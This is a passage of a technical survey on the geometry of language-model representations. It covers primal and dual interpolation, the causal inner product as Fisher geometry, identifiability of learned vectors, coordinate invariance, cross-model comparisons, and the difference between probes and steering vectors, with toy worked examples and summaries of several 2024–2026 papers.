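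A ruler for small steps doesn't settle what it means to go straight from one context to another. Because each prediction has two sets of coordinates, there are two natural answers, and Park and colleagues give this duality a central role. One can draw a straight line between the context vectors,

λ_t = (1 − t)λ₀ + tλ₁

or between the mean unembeddings,

φ_t = (1 − t)φ(λ₀) + tφ(λ₁)

and then find the context vector that produces φ_t. As t goes from 0 to 1, both lines lead from one prediction to the other, but usually through different predictions. (Neither is in general the shortest route under the Fisher–Rao metric.)

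Each line solves a minimisation problem. Write P₀ and P₁ for the predictions at the two ends and P for a candidate in between. The point λ_t minimises

(1 − t) KL(P ‖ P₀) + t KL(P ‖ P₁)

To prove this, we expand the sum into Σ P(y)[log P(y) − (1 − t) log P₀(y) − t log P₁(y)]. The softmax formula gives log P₀(y) = γ_y·λ₀ − A(λ₀), and likewise for P₁. So (1 − t) log P₀(y) + t log P₁(y) equals γ_y·λ_t minus a constant, which is the log-probability of y at λ_t up to another constant. The sum therefore equals KL(P ‖ P_λ_t) plus a number that doesn't depend on P, and it is smallest when P is the prediction at λ_t.

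The point φ_t minimises the sum with the arguments reversed:

(1 − t) KL(P₀ ‖ P) + t KL(P₁ ‖ P)

By the Bregman formula, the sum equals A(λ) − φ_t·λ plus a constant, where λ is the context vector that produces P. The sum's gradient is φ(λ) − φ_t, which is zero exactly when the candidate's mean unembedding, φ(λ), equals φ_t. A is convex, so that point is the minimum.

KL divergence is large when its second argument gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under its first. When the candidate P is the first argument, it therefore has to favour tokens that are plausible under both endpoints, so the line in λ behaves like AND. This also follows from the algebra, since each token's probability along that line is proportional to P₀(y)^(1−t) P₁(y)^t, which is small when either factor is very small. When P is the second argument, it has to give enough probability to tokens that are likely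 under either endpoint, so the line in φ behaves like OR.

In the toy example, the context vector (−2, 1) favours father, and its mirror image, (2, 1), favours mother. The table compares the midpoints of the two lines.

| Midpoint of | λ | father | mother | friend | Average KL, midpoint to ends | Average KL, ends to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in λ | (0, 1) | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
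| Line in φ | (0, 2.33) | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.047 | 1.26 | 0.57 |

Friend has a probability of only 0.047 at both ends, but father drops to 0.017 at one end and mother drops to 0.017 at the other, so friend's probability differs least between the ends. Interpolating in λ favors such a token, and friend's probability more than triples at the midpoint. The midpoint of the line in φ keeps friend at 0.047 and splits the rest equally between father and mother. This midpoint lies well above the λ midpoint in the plane, so a straight line in φ is a curve in λ.

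Park and colleagues interpolated along both lines in a language model, between a context that calls for Paris and one that calls for Berlin, and in CLIP, between captions for a black dog and a white dog. The line in λ behaved like AND and favoured outputs that fit both ends, which for the captions means images containing both colours. The line in φ behaved like OR and kept the probability on the outputs of the two ends, which were Paris or Berlin in the language model and a picture of a black dog or a white dog in CLIP.

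The AND result follows from the product formula, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee the OR result, which makes it more informative. A true OR would be the plain mixture (1 − t)P₀ + tP₁, whose mean unembedding is φ_t. The output layer usually can't produce this mixture, but the line in φ gives the closest prediction it can produce.

How close that is depends on the unembedding vectors. For example, three tokens might have one-dimensional unembeddings of −1, 0 and 1, with the ends of the line at λ = −5 and λ = 5. The token at −1 has a probability of 0.993 at the first end, the token at 1 has the same probability at the second, and the middle token has a probability of 0.007 at both. Halfway along the line in φ, the mean unembedding is 0. Only λ = 0 gives that mean, and it raises the middle token's probability to one third, even though that token is unlikely at both ends. The Paris and Berlin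 result therefore depends on the trained vectors, which must place few tokens directly between the two cities. Such tokens should be rare in thousands of dimensions, for the same reason that few tokens lie inside the convex hull of the others.

### The causal inner product at λ = 0

At λ = 0, as noted earlier, all V tokens are equally likely. The mean unembedding is then the plain average of the vocabulary, γ̄, and the output Fisher matrix is

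H(0) = (1/V) Σ (γ_y − γ̄)(γ_y − γ̄)ᵀ = Σ_vocab

where Σ_vocab is the vocabulary covariance, called Σ before. The causal inner product, which Park, Choe and Veitch estimate from the inverse of this matrix, is thus the information geometry of the output layer, frozen at a single point.

The inverse appears because H measures steps in λ, while a concept direction is a difference between unembedding vectors and so has the coordinates of a step in φ. A small step δ in λ changes φ by Hδ, so its squared length is δᵀHδ in λ coordinates and, equivalently, (Hδ)ᵀH⁻¹(Hδ) in φ coordinates. The same reasoning explains the 2024 steering rule, which multiplies a concept direction by Σ_vocab⁻¹. The result is the step in λ that would move φ along the concept direction if the model were at λ = 0. Dual steering makes the corresponding move from the model's current λ.

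Volpi and Malagò found the same link for word vectors years before either paper. They showed that, for centred vectors, the matrix of sums of squares and products is proportional to the Fisher matrix of the uniform distribution. They concluded that their measure of similarity reduces to the ordinary cosine between words when the Fisher matrix at the reference point is a multiple of the identity.

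Freezing the geometry amounts to replacing A by a quadratic approximation around zero:

A(λ) ≈ log V + γ̄·λ + ½ λᵀΣ_vocab λ

The approximation is accurate between (−1, 1) and (1, 1) in the toy example, where it gives a KL divergence of 1.33 nats and the true value is 1.36. It also gives 1.33 nats between (−6, 8) and (−8, 8), where father is almost certain at both points, but the true value is 0.00002. This failure is unavoidable for confident predictions, because the slope of A is φ, which stays within the convex hull of the unembedding vectors, while the slope of a quadratic function keeps growing. Also, a model with a standard final normalisation never reaches λ = 0 on any text, because the normalisation fixes the size of the context vector.

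### How far the two views agree

The two geometries can agree about right angles in every context, even where they disagree about lengths. The earlier vocabulary of king (0, 0), queen (2, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (3, 1) is an example. Each vector is a gender part, (2, 0) or nothing, plus a language part, (1, 1) or nothing. The logits add up in the same way, so gender and language are statistically independent in every prediction the layer can make. The output Fisher matrix is then

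H(λ) = v_G uuᵀ + v_L wwᵀ

where u = (2, 0) and w = (1, 1) are the two concept directions, and v_G and v_L measure how undecided the prediction is about gender and language. At λ = 0 both are 1/4, their maximum. Elsewhere they shrink by different amounts, but H⁻¹ still makes u and w perpendicular, and the clean steering step still points along (1, −1). In a perfectly compositional vocabulary, the frozen geometry gives the correct directions everywhere and only the lengths are wrong.

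A single token that takes no part in the concept is enough to make this fail. With father, mother and friend, the inverse of the vocabulary covariance turns the gender difference (2, 0) into a horizontal step in every context. At (−2, 1), the inverse of H turns the same difference into a step along roughly (1, 0.96), because the upward part is needed to keep the probability of friend from rising. At (0, 1), the horizontal step is correct to first order.

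In real models, the size of the gap depends on how one averages. Picozzi rescaled the unembedding vectors so that their plain covariance was the same in every direction, and examined the eigenvalues of H, which measure its size along its main directions. In models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank from the 2nd to the 80th. They would all be equal if the frozen geometry held up to an overall scale. So in a single context, a few directions matter far more than the vocabulary covariance would suggest.

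Xu measured the average gap over many documents in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu sorted the directions of the final hidden state by how widely the whole vocabulary spreads along them and divided them into 20 equal bands. In each band, Xu replaced the state's component with its average over other documents, then compared the squared change in the logits, counting every token equally, with the change in the prediction, approximated by the formula with H. The first quantity is V times the squared length of the step under the frozen geometry.

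Across most bands, the ratio of the two effects stayed within about a factor of two of its value for random directions. It rose steeply only in the last few bands, where the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies. Xu also compared changes of equal length. In every model, changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes did, but on average they altered the prediction several times as much. Xu supports the explanation that the leading candidates for the next token often differ along these directions. The effect varied a lot between documents. Depending on the model, the prediction changed more than it did for random directions in only 47 to 68% of them.

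So in most directions the frozen geometry approximates the average over contexts tolerably well, but it is a poor guide to any particular context. This seems to me consistent with its successes, which mostly concern how the vocabulary is arranged, but less consistent with its use as a rule for steering in every context.

The uniform distribution may not be the best point at which to fix the geometry. Volpi and Malagò trained 200-dimensional word vectors on Wikipedia and compared their similarity scores with human ratings in five datasets. Moving the reference point from the uniform distribution to the model's average word frequencies raised the correlation in all five, by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points. Replacing the Fisher matrix with the identity, which gives a Euclidean inner product, also raised it in all five, by 0.2 to 3.5 points across the two reference points. Each score is the best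 over a parameter that controls how the method compares distributions. These are older models and the ratings concern word meaning, not prediction, but the results are a reason to doubt that the geometry of predictions is best for every purpose.

The changing geometry is unreliable when the words that express a concept are very unlikely. If the next token is almost certainly a digit, for example, words for men and women have almost no probability. H is then nearly zero along the gender direction, its inverse is numerically unstable, and the angle between gender and language has little practical meaning there. This kind of geometry can measure how much a change affects the prediction in a given context, but it can't by itself support a statement such as "gender and language are independent in this model". The fixed inner product was designed to support such statements.

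The disagreement is partly between two stages of the same research programme. Veitch (2026) combined the two ideas in *The Geometry of Representations in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto. He argued that the softmax formula, together with the requirement that models can compose causally separable concepts, imposes a geometric structure in which exponential families play an important part. The king and queen vocabulary shows how that can work when the composition is exact. A direct test in a trained model would be to measure the angle between gender and language under H(λ)⁻¹ in many contexts where both are still undecided, and check whether it stays near 90 degrees as the prediction changes.

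## What stays the same when the coordinates change

Many sets of vectors give a model the same output probabilities. Switching from one set to another can change the raw cosines between vectors, but it preserves angles measured with the causal inner product or the output Fisher matrix. On a third view, a geometric property counts as a fact about the model only if all of these sets share it.

No one can distinguish two models by prompting if they give identical probabilities for every possible text. If the angle between the vectors for "father" and "mother" differs between two such models, it reflects only how each model stores its numbers and can't explain anything about the text they produce.

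### How far the outputs fix the vectors

If two models have equal outputs, an invertible matrix relates their context vectors, provided that the context vectors and the token differences both span the space. This result goes back to *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2021), and the spanning requirement is known as the diversity condition.

The proof is short. Choose a reference token and d other tokens whose differences from it point in independent directions, and make those differences the rows of a matrix D. Then Dλ lists the log-odds of the d tokens over the reference token. A second model with the same outputs, marked here with a prime, has the same log-odds in every context:

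Dλ = D′λ′, and so λ = D⁻¹D′λ′

The matrix D⁻¹D′ depends only on the token vectors, so it is the same for every context. It is invertible because the context vectors λ span the whole space.

Suppose the token vectors are (−1, 1) for father, (1, 1) for mother and (0, 0) for friend. If the log-odds of father and mother over friend are 3 and −1, the context vector (x, y) must satisfy −x + y = 3 and x + y = −1. The only solution is (−2, 1). Once we know the token vectors, the log-odds determine the context vector.

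Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that language models easily meet the condition on tokens. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The condition on contexts can still fail, for example when a model ends in LayerNorm without an added offset, because its context vectors then all lie in a subspace with one dimension fewer than the full space.

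Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to such cases. Suppose the vectors for king, queen, roi and reine have a third coordinate, and the third coordinate of every context vector is zero. The difference from king to queen could be (2, 0, 0) and the difference from roi to reine (2, 0, 5). These differences aren't parallel, but they have the same dot product with every context vector. Conversely, if the third coordinate of every token vector were zero, the third coordinate of each context vector could be anything, even the square of its first, without changing any probability.

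The extended theorem concerns only the parts of the vectors that affect a log-odds. Two models have equal outputs exactly when an invertible linear map relates these parts of their context vectors and a matching map relates these parts of their token differences. The models can have different numbers of dimensions, but the number that affect the output must be the same. Marconato and colleagues call that number the effective complexity. It is 2 in both examples above, although the vectors have three coordinates.

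### All or none

Which linear properties do all equivalent models share? The main example in Marconato and colleagues is relational linearity. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and append a query q, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model represents the query linearly if the context vector after the query is a linear function of the one before it, plus a constant:

λ(s + q) = Kλ(s) + k

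The matrix K and the vector k must be the same for every text. Taking the dot product of both sides with γ_yes − γ_no gives

log [P(yes | s + q) / P(no | s + q)] = Kᵀ(γ_yes − γ_no)·λ(s) + constant

So Kᵀ(γ_yes − γ_no) is a linear probe that, when applied to the context vector of the text alone, recovers the answer the model would give to the query.

Replacing every context vector λ with λ′ = Mλ turns the first equation into λ′(s + q) = MKM⁻¹λ′(s) + Mk, which has the same form. So if one model represents the query linearly, every equivalent model does too. The full theorem requires the equation to hold only within a subspace relevant to the answers. It also requires that the property not depend on parts of the vectors that never affect the output. For example, a probe that relied on a hidden third coordinate could fail in an equivalent model that stores something else there.

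Equivalent models share parallel differences only in the part of the vectors that affects the output. But researchers who plot the main directions of variation in trained models often see parallel differences in the full vectors, so the parts that don't affect the output must be small. Marconato and colleagues suggest that these models may meet the diversity condition, or that training favours some of the equivalent solutions over others. Their theorem explains why a linear property of one model would appear in all its equivalents, but not why any model has that property.

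### A family of linear claims

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, each of which depends on which changes to the vectors count as only a change of description. A group here is a set of reversible changes that includes every combination of its members. A complete claim specifies the group, the kind of object that represents the concept, the procedure for finding that object and the property the object is supposed to have.

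Finding the object and then changing the coordinates must give the same result as changing the coordinates and then finding the object, and the property must hold in both coordinate systems. The group of coordinate changes must also include every change that the architecture allows without altering the model's function.

The distinction between probes and steering vectors matters because they respond differently to a change of coordinates. When an invertible matrix M transforms the context vectors, a steering vector v becomes Mv because it is a difference between context vectors. A probe β must become M⁻ᵀβ to keep its dot product with the context vector. Both are lists of d numbers, and researchers often use one as the other. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can turn probes into steering vectors consistently in all coordinate systems unless it also uses an inner product.

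In the example with father, mother and friend, adding the same probe to two models with identical predictions gives different results. Let M add the first coordinate of each context vector to its second, so that (−2, 1) becomes (−2, −1). The token vectors change to match, so the predictions stay the same. The vector for mother minus the vector for father, which is the perfect probe, is (2, 0) in both models. Adding this probe to the context vector raises the log-odds of mother over father from −4 to 0 in both models, but the probability of friend ends at 0.155 in the original model and at 0.576 in the rewritten one.

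Euclidean steering therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Dual steering instead adds the probe to the mean unembedding φ. Since φ is an average of token vectors, it changes the same way as the probe, so the result doesn't depend on the coordinates.

Lengths raise a similar problem. Yao and colleagues discuss a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who estimated one vector, added it to the model's internal state, and separately removed the state's component along it. The vector's length affects the result of the first intervention, but only its direction matters for the second. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims about what the "refusal direction" is.

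The table shows which coordinate changes preserve some common properties. The first column covers any invertible matrix and a shift. The second covers rotations, reflections, shifts and a uniform change of scale, and the third covers all of these except the change of scale.

| Property | Any invertible matrix | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lie on one line, or differences are parallel | Survives | Survives | Survives |
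| Best accuracy any linear probe can reach | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Two differences are at right angles | Changes | Survives | Survives |
| Cosine between two differences | Changes | Survives | Survives |
| Accuracy of a probe fitted with a penalty on its length | Can change | Can change | Survives |
| Length of a steering vector | Changes | Changes | Survives |

Probe accuracy appears twice because a good probe can exist without the fitting procedure finding it. If M halves the first coordinate of every context vector, the probe (2, 0) must become (4, 0) to give the same scores. A penalty on squared length then increases from 4 to 16, so fitting with that penalty may produce a less accurate probe.

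Orthogonality can change with the coordinates under the ordinary dot product, but not under the causal inner product or an inner product built from any other weighting of the tokens that depends only on the outputs. In the earlier vocabulary of king, queen, roi and reine, leaving out reine changed the angle between gender and language from 90 degrees to 60, and each angle is the same in every equivalent model. Requiring invariance therefore rules out the raw cosine, but leaves open whether the inner product should be fixed or change with the prediction.

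Yao and colleagues argue that once Park and colleagues and their critics state the geometry they assume, their dispute over orthogonality becomes a question of which inner product supports the claim. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

Which changes of coordinates should count is also debatable. Marconato and colleagues place no limits on the functions that the earlier layers can compute, so they allow every invertible matrix. Yao and colleagues count only the changes that the architecture can make. For example, in a model that ends in RMSNorm, one can halve the first learned gain and double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector, which changes the cosines but no logit. With weight tying, this would also change the input vectors, so the rest of the network would have to compensate.

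The most natural objection is that training produces one particular set of vectors, and their geometry is a fact about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that a researcher who wants to make a more general claim must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. This seems reasonable, because an engineer who wants to steer one model can use whatever works in its coordinates, while a theory of how language models represent gender has to hold for more than one model.

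### Models that are only nearly equal

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, and a small KL divergence between their predictions doesn't guarantee similar vectors. For example, suppose four token vectors of length 10 point north, east, south and west, and each context vector has length 1 and points towards the token that should come next.

| Token | First model | Second model |
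|---|---|---|
| father | east | east |
| mother | north | west |
| friend | west | north |
| relative | south | south |

Both models give the correct token a probability of about 0.9999, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.00045 nats in every context. The step from father to mother is identical to the step from relative to friend in the first model, but perpendicular to it in the second. An invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, so two models with exactly the same output probabilities could not differ in this way.

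The two models differ on tokens that are very unlikely in both. When "father" should come next, the probability of "mother" is about 1 in 22,000 in the first model and 1 in 485 million in the second. This difference barely affects the KL divergence, which weights each token by its probability. But concept directions depend on comparing words like "father" and "mother", and the word for the opposite concept is often very unlikely in context.

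Nielsen and colleagues proved the general result with a similar construction. Lengthening the token vectors makes the predictions arbitrarily close in KL divergence, while the context vectors stay fixed and no linear map relates them. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related vectors, never rose above 0.001.

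They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can arrange classes differently. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal outputs, because the outputs of these two differed by a KL divergence of about 1.1.

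Comparing logits gives a better guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shift each model's logits to average zero, then measure the root mean squared distance between the two models' lists of logits. They prove that a small distance guarantees a high canonical correlation, provided that the logits vary enough in every dimension of the context vectors. In the compass example, the squared logit distance is 200, so this measure detects the disagreement that KL divergence misses.

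KL divergence does limit the logit distance if both models give every token a probability of at least τ, for some τ below one third:

squared logit distance ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) × KL

In the compass example, however, the smallest probability is about 2 in a billion, so the bound allows a squared distance of about 350 million. In a model with 250,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1 in 250,000 and is usually far smaller, so the bound has little practical use.

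The result affects distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to copy a larger "teacher". Training usually minimises the KL divergence between their predictions. In the 2026 paper's experiments on image data, students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved more of its linear structure than students trained with KL divergence. On one dataset, a linear probe could separate attributes in the logit-trained student's vectors but not in the KL-trained student's.

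Training may still make vectors more similar than the theorems guarantee. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks with 16 to 256 units per layer on an artificial classification task. The wider networks learned more similar vectors across runs, and their outputs were closer under a measure that compares variation in log-probabilities. The theorem for that measure gives no useful guarantee unless the distance is below 1/(2d). For d = 2,000, this threshold is 0.00025, while the two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart.

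### Comparing ten trained models

A single-author preprint that Picozzi released in September 2026 compares real language models without aligning their vectors. The ten models come from seven training pipelines and use four tokenizers, which are the systems that divide text into tokens. Picozzi gave each model the same 200 sentence openings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the Fisher–Rao distance between its predictions for every pair:

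distance = 2 arccos Σ √(P(y)Q(y))

The distance is zero for identical predictions and π for predictions with no tokens in common. In the example with father, mother and friend, the distance from (−2, 1) is 1.29 to (0, 1) and 2.53 to (2, 1). The 200 openings form 19,900 pairs, and each model gives one distance per pair. We can compare how two models rank these pairs by distance even if their vocabularies differ, because each distance is between two predictions from the same model.

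The models' rankings of output distances agreed at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.62 for distances between mid-network activations (internal vectors) and 0.61 for last-layer ones. The output distances agreed better than either set of activation distances in all 29 pairs of models that differed in both family and tokenizer. Neither similar spelling in the sentence openings nor simple word-sequence statistics seems to explain the agreement, since at least 98% of it remained after Picozzi controlled for each. When he converted every prediction into probabilities for the next byte of text, so that all models had the same possible outputs, models with different tokenizers still agreed at 0.91.

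The gap between 0.88 and 0.61 is harder to interpret, because Picozzi used Fisher–Rao distance for the outputs and cosine distance for the activations. Two models' last-layer vectors could be related exactly by an invertible matrix, and cosine distance could still rank the pairs differently in each model. The 0.61 therefore doesn't show that the models' final vectors contain different information. A measure that ignores invertible linear changes, such as canonical correlation, would have made a fairer comparison.

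In a control experiment, Picozzi applied random invertible matrices to the activations. The activations' agreement fell steadily as the matrices became more uneven, while the output agreement stayed the same. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show how arbitrary the original coordinates were. An agreement of 0.61 is quite high for a quantity that the outputs don't determine, which suggests that training makes the models' cosines similar even though the softmax formula doesn't require it.

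Some of the output agreement is unavoidable. For ten pairs of models with the same tokenizer, Picozzi calculated the minimum agreement implied by the measured differences between their predictions. This minimum was between 0.61 and 0.67, and the actual agreement was between 0.76 and 0.83. He also trained models with different architectures on artificial languages and found that the language determined the output distances almost completely. However, the comparison included only models that predicted their language closely, so almost no other result was possible.

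The distances carry some information about meaning. Picozzi described each prompt by its distances to a fixed set of reference prompts, then trained a classifier on one model's descriptions to choose among eight semantic categories. The classifier was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 72% on the same model and 12.5% by chance. But these are distances between whole predictions, so they don't separate a change of gender from a change of language. Separating the two requires a direction for each concept and a rule for comparing the directions.

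## Whether one direction can read a concept

The fixed inner product and the information geometry both start from a direction that represents a concept. One can use it to score the context vector λ, or add it to λ. A direction suited to scoring is a reader of λ, and one suited to adding is a displacement of λ. In the 2026 paper, Park and colleagues assume that someone has already found a reader β that gives the probability of the concept exactly:

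P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b) for every λ

Here W = 1 means the concept has its target value, such as female. Their proof that dual steering preserves the off-target distribution depends on this assumption. They say it is unclear what makes an ideal probe or how best to find one.

### Five ways to build a probe

The simplest probe is the difference between two unembedding vectors, such as γ_mother − γ_father. Its score is exactly the pair's log-odds at every λ, including vectors that no text would produce. Averaging the differences of many pairs gives a probe whose score is exactly the average of the pairs' log-odds, also at every λ. Both probes can be built without any text.

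The other three methods need two groups of contexts, one that calls for the concept's base value and one that calls for its target value. Logistic regression fits β and b to the group labels. The primal mean difference is the average λ of the target group minus the average λ of the base group. The dual mean difference is the same subtraction with the mean unembeddings, φ(λ), in place of λ.

| Construction | Kind of direction | What it gives |
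|---|---|---|
| Difference of one pair's unembedding vectors | Reader | The pair's exact log-odds |
| Average difference over many pairs | Reader | The exact average of the pairs' log-odds |
| Logistic regression on context vectors | Reader | The best fit to the group labels |
| Primal mean difference | Displacement | The average step in λ between the groups |
| Dual mean difference | Reader | The average step in φ between the groups |

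The dual mean difference counts as a reader because φ is an average of token vectors. If one group of contexts strongly predicts male words and the other strongly predicts female words, the difference is close to a weighted average of female word vectors minus a weighted average of male word vectors.

The two mean differences can point in noticeably different directions. Suppose father, mother and friend are the only tokens, the base context is (−2, 1), and the target context is (1, 2), where mother has a probability of 0.84. The primal difference is (3, 1), and the dual difference is about (1.65, 0.005), which is almost parallel to the perfect probe (2, 0). A displacement needs the upward part of the primal difference, because without it the probability of friend would rise from 0.05 to 0.11. When the difference is used to read the concept, the upward part is an error, because it raises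 the score of contexts higher in the plane, and height doesn't affect the odds of mother over father. Averaging over many contexts removes such errors only if the two groups of contexts differ only in the concept.

### Why readers and displacements are easy to confuse

A displacement always works as a reader to some extent. If v is the primal mean difference, the target group's average score v·λ exceeds the base group's by ‖v‖², which is positive. Likewise, adding a reader β to λ raises the score β·λ by ‖β‖². So an experiment that checks only whether two groups separate, or whether a concept becomes more likely, can't show whether a direction is a displacement or a reader. Nguyen and Leng, for example, use differences between internal states both to pick true answers and to steer. Park and colleagues call adding β to λ a type mismatch and classify the primal mean difference as a displacement,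 but they also test the mean difference as a probe.

The best reader can also differ from the mean difference because of how contexts vary within each group. Suppose the means of the male and female contexts differ by (1, 0), and within each group both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The second coordinate is then correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate removes part of that noise and widens the gap between the groups from 1 standard deviation to 1.67. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance gives this direction, (1, −0.8), which is called the Fisher discriminant. It is a better reader than (1, 0), but adding it to a male context would also lower the second coordinate, which has the same average in both groups.

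Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in the middle layers of three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They computed a series of directions from a version of the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference, and tested each one for reading and steering truthfulness and sentiment. With the best reading directions, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. For steering, they compared directions at strengths that changed the predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best reading direction was.

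How much the confusion mattered in practice depended on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best reading direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions with a formula, so the results may not extend to probes trained by logistic regression.

When a probe is trained on fewer examples than dimensions, many directions usually separate the two groups perfectly, and the penalty on the probe's length determines which one the fit returns. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions estimated from two halves of the same data. For English text in one model, agreement was 0.86 between the two mean differences and 0.52 between the two sets of logistic weights. The comparison used one fixed penalty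 and did not choose layers for probe stability, so a better-tuned probe might be more consistent. Still, two probes that are equally accurate on natural contexts can give different scores when λ moves away from those contexts.

A concept can be readable even where steering fails. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes scored above 0.7 on five families of factual concepts in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The paper's measure of linear access was zero for all five, and steering had no effect. At the output layer, a displacement v changes the logit of each token y by γ_y·v, so one can calculate in advance which tokens it will favour.

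### When one probe can serve several pairs

Even a perfect reader for father and mother may fail for other words. Add king, with the vector (−1, −1), and queen, with the vector (1, 0), to the toy vocabulary. The difference from king to queen is (2, 1), while the difference from father to mother is (2, 0). For a context vector λ = (x, y), the log-odds are

mother over father: 2x
queen over king: 2x + y

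The two are equal only when y = 0. At (−2, 1), for example, they are −4 and −3.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a prediction splits into a gender part and a part for everything else exactly when this equality holds. If the prediction splits, the probability of queen is the probability of female times the probability of monarch, and likewise for the other three words. The odds of queen over king and of mother over father then both equal the odds of female over male. Conversely, if all pairs have the same log-odds, those log-odds define the probability of female, and adding the probabilities of the two words in each pair gives the probabilities of monarch and parent.

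This condition is stricter than the 2024 definition of a concept direction, which requires the differences to be parallel but allows them to have different lengths. Suppose the differences were (2, 0) and (3, 0). One direction would still rank contexts correctly for both pairs. But at x = 1 the probability of the female word would be 0.88 within one pair and 0.95 within the other, so no single σ(β·λ + b) could give both probabilities.

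Park and colleagues measure a concept across many pairs by dividing the total probability of the target words by the total probability of all the words in the pairs. The table gives this ratio, the concept probability, at three context vectors that all score 0 on the father–mother probe.

| λ | Log-odds, mother over father | Log-odds, queen over king | Concept probability | Best local reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
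| (0, −2) | 0 | −2 | 0.13 | (2, 1.08) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | (2, 0.50) |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0.53 | (2, −0.08) |

The concept probability is an average over the pairs, weighted by how likely each pair is. At (0, −2), king and queen have 97% of the four words' probability, so the result is close to queen's share of that pair, 0.12. At (0, 2), father and mother have 93%, and the result is close to one half.

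Averaging the two differences doesn't solve the problem. The average probe, (2, 0.5), has scores of −1, 0 and 1 at the three points, or probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. At (0, 2), its probability of 0.73 is further from the true 0.53 than the father–mother probe's 0.50. The average gives both pairs equal weight, but the prediction at (0, 2) hardly involves king and queen.

The last column of the table shows the direction in which the logit of the concept probability rises fastest. This logit is the logarithm of the female words' total probability minus the logarithm of the male words' total, so its gradient is

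average γ of the female words − average γ of the male words

with each word weighted by its current probability. A single probe gives the concept probability everywhere only if this direction never changes. In the toy vocabulary it turns as probability moves from monarchs to parents.

For the assumption to hold at every λ, the set of female vectors must be an exact copy of the set of male vectors, shifted by β. To see this, write the assumption as

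Σ exp(γ_female·λ) = exp(b) Σ exp((γ_male + β)·λ)

Exponentials with different vectors in the exponent are linearly independent, so the two sides can agree for every λ only if they contain the same vectors. When both sides have the same number of words, b must be zero. In LLaMA-2, the differences for a concept share a common component but also vary a good deal, so a probe cannot be exact, and the question is how good an approximation it can be.

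The approximation may be good in one region and poor in another. If the pairs' log-odds differ by at most 0.1, their odds agree to within about 10%. But Wang and colleagues point out that pairs that agree at one point may disagree nearby. For example, two pairs with differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have log-odds of 0 at λ = (0, 0). Along the path (t, 2t), their log-odds are t and 2t, which are equal only at t = 0.

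### Testing the probes on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues tested the two mean differences in Gemma-3-4B and in MetaCLIP-2, a version of CLIP. For Gemma, they collected words that the model predicts after openings such as "I don't want to" and used Claude to turn them into over 300 counterfactual token pairs for concepts such as verb⇒third-person, verb⇒past and English⇒French. Some matches were not one to one. For instance, "purchase" and "buy" both correspond to the French "acheter", so they added the probabilities of the two English words.

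They then took 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and recorded the context vectors for the first 256 tokens of each. A context entered the base group if its three most likely next tokens were all base words, with a combined probability of at least 0.7. They formed the target group by the same rule, using target words. They split the contexts into training and test sets and computed both mean differences from the training set.

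For MetaCLIP-2, images take the place of tokens. They came from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and from a synthetic set of coloured shapes. Park's team wrote captions for each value of a concept, such as dog and cat, using various other objects and openings like "a photo of". An image of a dog with a bicycle is paired with an image of a cat with a bicycle. An image with both a dog and a cat has no counterpart, so it counts as neutral.

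Both mean differences separated the held-out base contexts from the held-out target contexts across the experiments. This shows that a single direction is enough to identify clear cases of a concept in natural text. The result is less informative about unclear cases because the selection rule for Gemma removes them. In the base group, base words have a probability of at least 0.7 and target words at most 0.3, so the concept probability is at most 0.3. In the target group, it is at least 0.7. The histograms therefore contain no contexts between 0.3 and 0.7, which is the range that steering has to cross.

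Park and colleagues also followed context vectors along steering paths, comparing the probe's score at each step with the concept probability. If the assumption held, any two context vectors with the same score would have the same concept probability. Vectors on the dual steering paths typically had a lower concept probability than natural contexts with the same score, so Park and colleagues conclude that the assumption doesn't strictly hold in practice.

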